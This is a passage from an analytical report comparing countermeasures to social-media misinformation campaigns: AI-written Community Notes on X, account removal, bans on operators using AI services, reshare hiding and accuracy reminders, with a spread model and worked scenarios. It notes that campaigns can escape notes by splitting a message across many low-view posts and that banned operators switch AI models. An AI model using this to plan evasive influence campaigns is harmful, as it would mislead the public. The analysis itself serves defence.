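Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own system wrote 52% of the notes shown to the public in June 2026. When both the system and another writer had proposed notes on the same post, the system was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. The total number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% in a little over a year, with help from AI writers.

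Even the first note on a post may come too late. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest of the feeds from which AI writers choose, and about ten hours old when it entered the smallest. A tenth of posts entered the largest feed within nine minutes of being posted. The AI writer then has to write the note and volunteers have to rate it before readers see it, which adds to the delay.

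The need for ratings also favours a campaign that spreads its message over many small posts. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to appear, so X's system skips posts that too few people are likely to see. Forty reworded complaints with a few hundred views each could escape notes entirely, while a single complaint with the same total audience might get one. AI-made pictures and videos are another weakness. Li and Bakker's system had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content, and they suggest adding tools such as reverse image search.

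Notes do only a little harm to legitimate users. Among raters who found fault with a note, 37% called the AI notes unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Notes also take volunteers' time. X's system limits this by deleting notes that seem likely to fail, and it produced 52% of the published notes with only 22% of all ratings.

### Comparing the measures

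| Measure | What it reduces | Measured effect | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts with an established audience | Seed posts, and reshares by followers | Less misinformation after January 2021, by an unknown amount | Real people lose their accounts |
| Removing fake accounts | Seed posts and fake engagement | Depends on how fast the operator replaces them | Some people lose accounts by mistake |
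| Banning an operator from an AI service | Seed posts, until the operator switches models | Some campaign accounts stayed active | Small, unless the company bans the wrong customers |
| Hiding all reshares | The reshare rate | Nearly a third less of the feed from untrustworthy sources | Less political news and lower news knowledge |
| Accuracy reminders | The reshare rate | 2.6% fewer earlier sharers in the next hour on Facebook; a 3.7% to 6.3% lower chance of sharing on Twitter | An occasional advertisement |
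| Community Notes | The reshare rate of a particular post | 46% fewer reposts after a note, 12% fewer over the post's life | Some unnecessary notes, and volunteers' time |

The percentages in the table measure different things, but the model allows a rough comparison. In the 100-post campaign, reminders that lowered r by 2.6% throughout would reduce the total from 500 shares to about 453, though this assumption is generous because the effect on Facebook was brief. If every seed post got a note and lost 11.6% of its reposts, the total would be about 454. A platform could achieve the same reduction by stopping nine or ten of the 100 seed posts before anyone reshared them.

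Removing accounts therefore looks stronger if the platform removes them quickly. If replacing an account takes two days, removal would limit the campaign more than either reminders or notes as long as fake accounts lasted less than about 19 days on average. If they lasted longer, reminders or notes would do more, provided that reminders reached every user and notes every post, as the comparison assumes. The calculation also assumes that a new account is as useful as the one it replaces, which understates the value of removing accounts that have followers.

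For a campaign with 10,000 posts and an r of 0.05, the case for removal is stronger still. Lowering r by 2.6% would prevent only about 14 of its 10,526 shares. Even if the aim is only to reduce the 526 human shares, a platform could prevent as many by stopping fewer than 3% of the seed posts.

Removing accounts loses its advantage over slowing resharing once a story spreads beyond the accounts that started it. If X had suspended @KarNiloufar an hour after the strike on Evin Prison, copies of the video that other people had uploaded would have stayed up. A note on the minister's post could have told his audience that the clip was fake. In the water company's campaign, suspending Dana and her twenty fake supporters in the first minute might have kept the post out of Marek's feed. After the radio host has repeated the complaint on air, most of the host's listeners will not see a note on Dana's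 post or learn that she was suspended.
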